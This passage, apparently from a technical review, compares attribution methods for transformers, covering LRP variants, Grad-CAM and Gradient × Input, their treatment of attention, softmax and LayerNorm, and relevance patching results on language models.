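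The last block alone gives most of the new method's benefit. Including the other blocks improves each figure by only one or two points. Relevance times gradient gave much worse results when read at a block near the input, with an overlap of 39.06%.

Partial LRP scored the same whether it explained the predicted class or the correct one, and Chefer and colleagues describe it as class-agnostic in practice. Their own method improved slightly when it explained the correct class, to 16.04% and 55.04%. On film reviews, partial LRP highlighted both positive and negative words in the same sentence. Chefer and colleagues suspect this helped its score, because the human annotators had marked complete sentences.

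### Grad-CAM on tokens

Grad-CAM can't use the output of the last block in ViT-B/16. Only the classification token reaches the classifier from there, so the gradient is zero for all 196 patches. Chefer and colleagues used the last attention map instead, treating each head as a channel. The table shows the results for that version.

Another option is to read Grad-CAM just before the last attention layer, where the patch tokens can still affect the score. However, averaging the gradient causes a new problem there. Suppose the layer has one head and the classification token gives patch $u$ an attention weight of $A_u$. If the attention weights are held fixed and normalisation is ignored, the gradient at that patch is $A_u g$, with the same vector $g$ for every patch. The two maps are then

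$$M_{\text{act×grad}}(u) = A_u\, g^T x_u, \qquad M_{\text{Grad-CAM}}(u) = \bar{A}\, g^T x_u$$

where $x_u$ is the patch's token and $\bar{A}$ is the average attention weight over the patches. Grad-CAM has averaged away the attention. If two patches both have $g^T x_u = 2$ and attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, activation times gradient gives them 1.8 and 0.2, while Grad-CAM gives both 1. A patch that the classification token ignored can therefore be as bright as one it relied on.

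Grad-CAM doesn't always fail on transformers. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, it beat AttnLRP in the pointing game on ViT-B/16, although large objects made that test easy.

### Rules for attention and normalisation

Full propagation has to handle three operations that the basic LRP rules don't cover well. One is the product $AV$, because both factors depend on the input. Chefer and colleagues prove that applying the basic rule to both factors gives each of them the full relevance, which doubles the total. AttnLRP gives each factor half:

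$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji} V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R(O_{jp})$$

The formula for $V$ has the same terms but sums over $j$ instead of $p$.

For a softmax with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, AttnLRP uses the rule

$$R(x_i) = x_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \Big)$$

This is Gradient × Input for the softmax, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows. For inputs of 2 and 0, the softmax outputs 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input gets 0.24 and the second gets 0. The remaining 0.76 is assigned to a hidden bias. Achtibat and colleagues argue that including this bias is appropriate because a softmax gives equal positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero.

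Normalisation causes a more serious problem for gradients. LayerNorm rescales each token to a standard size, so multiplying all of a token's values by the same positive number leaves the output almost unchanged. If the score $S$ depends on a token $x$ only through such a layer, then $S(cx) = S(x)$, and differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = 0$$

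The Gradient × Input scores therefore add up to zero, whatever the class score is. This happens in ViT-B/16 and GPT-2 even if the backward pass stops right after the last block, because both have a normalisation layer between that block and the output. At the last grid of a ResNet, the scores instead add up to the logit minus its bias.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and LayerNorm as the main causes of unreliable gradient explanations. Its method treats the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants in the backward pass, which makes both operations linear. Like that method, AttnLRP passes relevance through LayerNorm unchanged, but it also propagates relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys.

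Keeping the scale constant restores the total, but it ignores how each input affects the scale. Suppose a layer divides its inputs by their length and the score is the first output. For inputs of 3 and 4, the length is 5 and the score is 0.6. Gradient × Input gives 0.384 and −0.384, while a constant scale gives 0.6 and 0. Setting the 3 to zero would lower the score by 0.6, as the constant scale predicts. But setting the 4 to zero would raise the score to 1, even though the constant scale attributes nothing to that input. The error should be smaller in a real token with hundreds of values, where one value usually has little effect on the length.

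### How well full propagation works

Lee and Millan Arias compared AttnLRP with gradient methods on ViT-B/16, using 1,000 images. They blurred four 16×16 patches at a time, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two output curves. AttnLRP scored 1.46 (higher is better) and integrated gradients 0.10. Gradient × Input scored −0.003, hardly better than a random order at −0.023. But the test penalizes noisy maps because it ranks each patch by its highest pixel value. Averaging over each patch might have helped the gradient methods, as blurring helped integrated gradients on convolutional networks.

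Their own software, DynamicLRP, also scored 1.46. It defines rules for 47 basic tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, rather than for whole layers, so a new architecture needs no new code if it uses the same operations. Across 15 models, including language models, speech models and the state-space model Mamba, it had a rule for 31,440 of 31,465 operations. This shows that relevance can pass through almost all the operations in these networks, but not that the resulting maps are faithful.

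In the ViT test, DynamicLRP used the gamma rule in the linear layers and skipped the softmax, so its score is not evidence for the softmax rule. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested the difference more directly, on a model that predicts how cells respond to perturbations. Replacing AttnLRP with constant attention weights in part of the model barely changed the relevance ranking of the genes, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946. Propagating relevance through the attention weights may therefore matter less than handling normalisation correctly, though one biological model is weak evidence for vision or language. In three faithfulness tests in the same paper, AttnLRP scored 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140, while attention rollout scored 0.017, −0.002 and 0.885.

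DynamicLRP's results on text are harder to interpret. When the answer to a question was a passage in a given text, the most relevant token fell inside the model's predicted answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. But a model like RoBERTa uses each token's own final state to decide whether that token starts or ends the answer, and the residual connections carry relevance straight back to the same token. The test is therefore fairly easy to pass, and the comparison included no gradient method.

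Achtibat and colleagues found visible noise in their relevance maps for vision transformers but not for language models, so they use the gamma rule only in the linear layers of vision transformers. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore the positional encoding, which represents each token's position. These methods lose the relevance that reaches this encoding, so their explanations don't show when a patch's position mattered.

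According to *HiLRP*, AttnLRP conserves relevance only in transformers where every token attends to every other. Swin and similar networks restrict attention to small windows and merge neighbouring tokens, which shrinks the token grid with depth. On such networks, earlier rules either stop at an unsupported layer or lose relevance without warning. *HiLRP* tested 14 methods on 10 architectures and found no earlier method reliable on every family of vision transformers.

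### When the hidden score is the goal

Full propagation also gives every hidden neuron a relevance score. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the documentation of the AttnLRP library LXT, describes these scores as a by-product. Achtibat and colleagues used them to find neurons that affected a language model's next word. For the prompt "Ice bears live in the", switching off one neuron and activating others changed the answer from "Arctic" to "Desert" or "Candy Store". This is a more direct test than a heatmap allows, but it is only one example.

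Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, define what such hidden scores measure. They start from a walk, which passes through one neuron $n^{(l)}$ in each layer $l$ from the input (layer 0) to the output (layer $L$). The relevance of a walk is the product of the shares that LRP passes on at each step:

$$R(n^{(0)}, \dots, n^{(L)}) = R(n^{(L)}) \prod_{l=1}^{L} R(n^{(l-1)} \mid n^{(l)})$$

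The relevances of all walks add up to 1. Different versions of LRP add up different sets of walks.

| Procedure | Quantity | Walks it adds up |
|---|---|---|
| Full propagation | $R(n^{(0)}, n^{(L)})$ | All walks between an input and the chosen output |
| LRP stopped at layer $l$ | $R(n^{(l)}, n^{(L)})$ | All walks through a hidden neuron to the output |
| Concept relevance propagation | $R(n^{(0)}, n^{(l)}, n^{(L)})$ | Only walks that pass through both the input and the hidden neuron |

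Stopping early therefore gives a hidden neuron its complete relevance but adds together all the inputs that the walks lead to.

The separate relevances of two hidden neurons also don't show whether the same walks pass through both. To test their joint score, Xiong and colleagues removed two groups of neurons, $S_1$ and $S_2$, separately and together, and calculated

$$f - f_{\setminus S_1} - f_{\setminus S_2} + f_{\setminus S_1, S_2}$$

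where $f$ is the network's output and the subscripts show which groups are missing. For channels in VGG16, this interaction had a correlation of 0.53 with the joint relevance and almost none (0.0005) with the sum of the separate relevances. For clusters of similar positions, the correlations were closer, at 0.40 and 0.33.

Normalisation makes scores comparable between layers because they add up to the same total in every layer. But Xiong and colleagues tested only a small dense network, VGG16 and a recurrent network. Their definition also assumes that the contributions to each neuron add up to a positive number, which often isn't true in transformers.

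### Relevance patching compared with gradients

Hidden scores in language models can be checked by direct intervention. Activation patching runs a model on one prompt, replaces the activation of one component with its value from a second prompt, and measures how the output changes. This requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with an LRP coefficient $\rho_n$, which is the factor that turns an activation into its relevance:

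$$\hat{c}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\big)^T \rho_n$$

Here $n(x)$ is the activation of component $n$ for prompt $x$. Both estimates need two forward passes and one backward pass.

Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts such as "After Ann and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", which the model should complete with "Ann". The second prompt in each pair swaps the names. The table shows how well each estimate correlates with activation patching. The residual stream is the running sum that the residual connections carry from block to block.

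| Model | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, LRP | Attention outputs, gradient | Attention outputs, LRP | MLP outputs, gradient | MLP outputs, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
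| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

LRP agrees with the interventions better than gradients do in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The advantage is large for the residual stream in every model and for the MLP outputs in most of them. For attention outputs, gradients already reach about 0.88 or more in six of the eight models. LRP adds little there, and in GPT-2 Small it does slightly worse.

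Jafari and colleagues used LRP-0 for the linear layers and no special rule for attention, so LRP differs from the gradient in this experiment in only three ways. They treated the normalisation scale as a constant, replaced the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input, and halved the relevance at multiplicative gates in Qwen2 and Gemma2. The LRP advantage must therefore come from these changes, none of which would make a difference in a plain ReLU network.

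Treating the scale as constant probably works well for this task because swapping two names hardly changes the length of a token. If a swap changed it a lot, the gradient might do better than LRP, or both methods might fail. LRP's correlations fall to between 0.55 and 0.62 on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the good results on small models may not carry over to much larger ones. Even when the correlation is high, the estimated effects may be the wrong size.

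LRP's advantage over integrated gradients is smaller. Jafari and colleagues used both methods to find the parts of Pythia-70M that make a verb agree with its subject. They measured how much of the model's performance remained when only those parts kept their normal activations. The two methods were about equally faithful overall, though LRP was somewhat better in some versions of the test. Integrated gradients needed ten steps along the path, whereas LRP needed one backward pass.

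*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses relevance patching to find such parts too, but it also treats the attention weights as constants, so the two studies use slightly different LRP rules. The correlations in the table apply only to the version without an attention rule.
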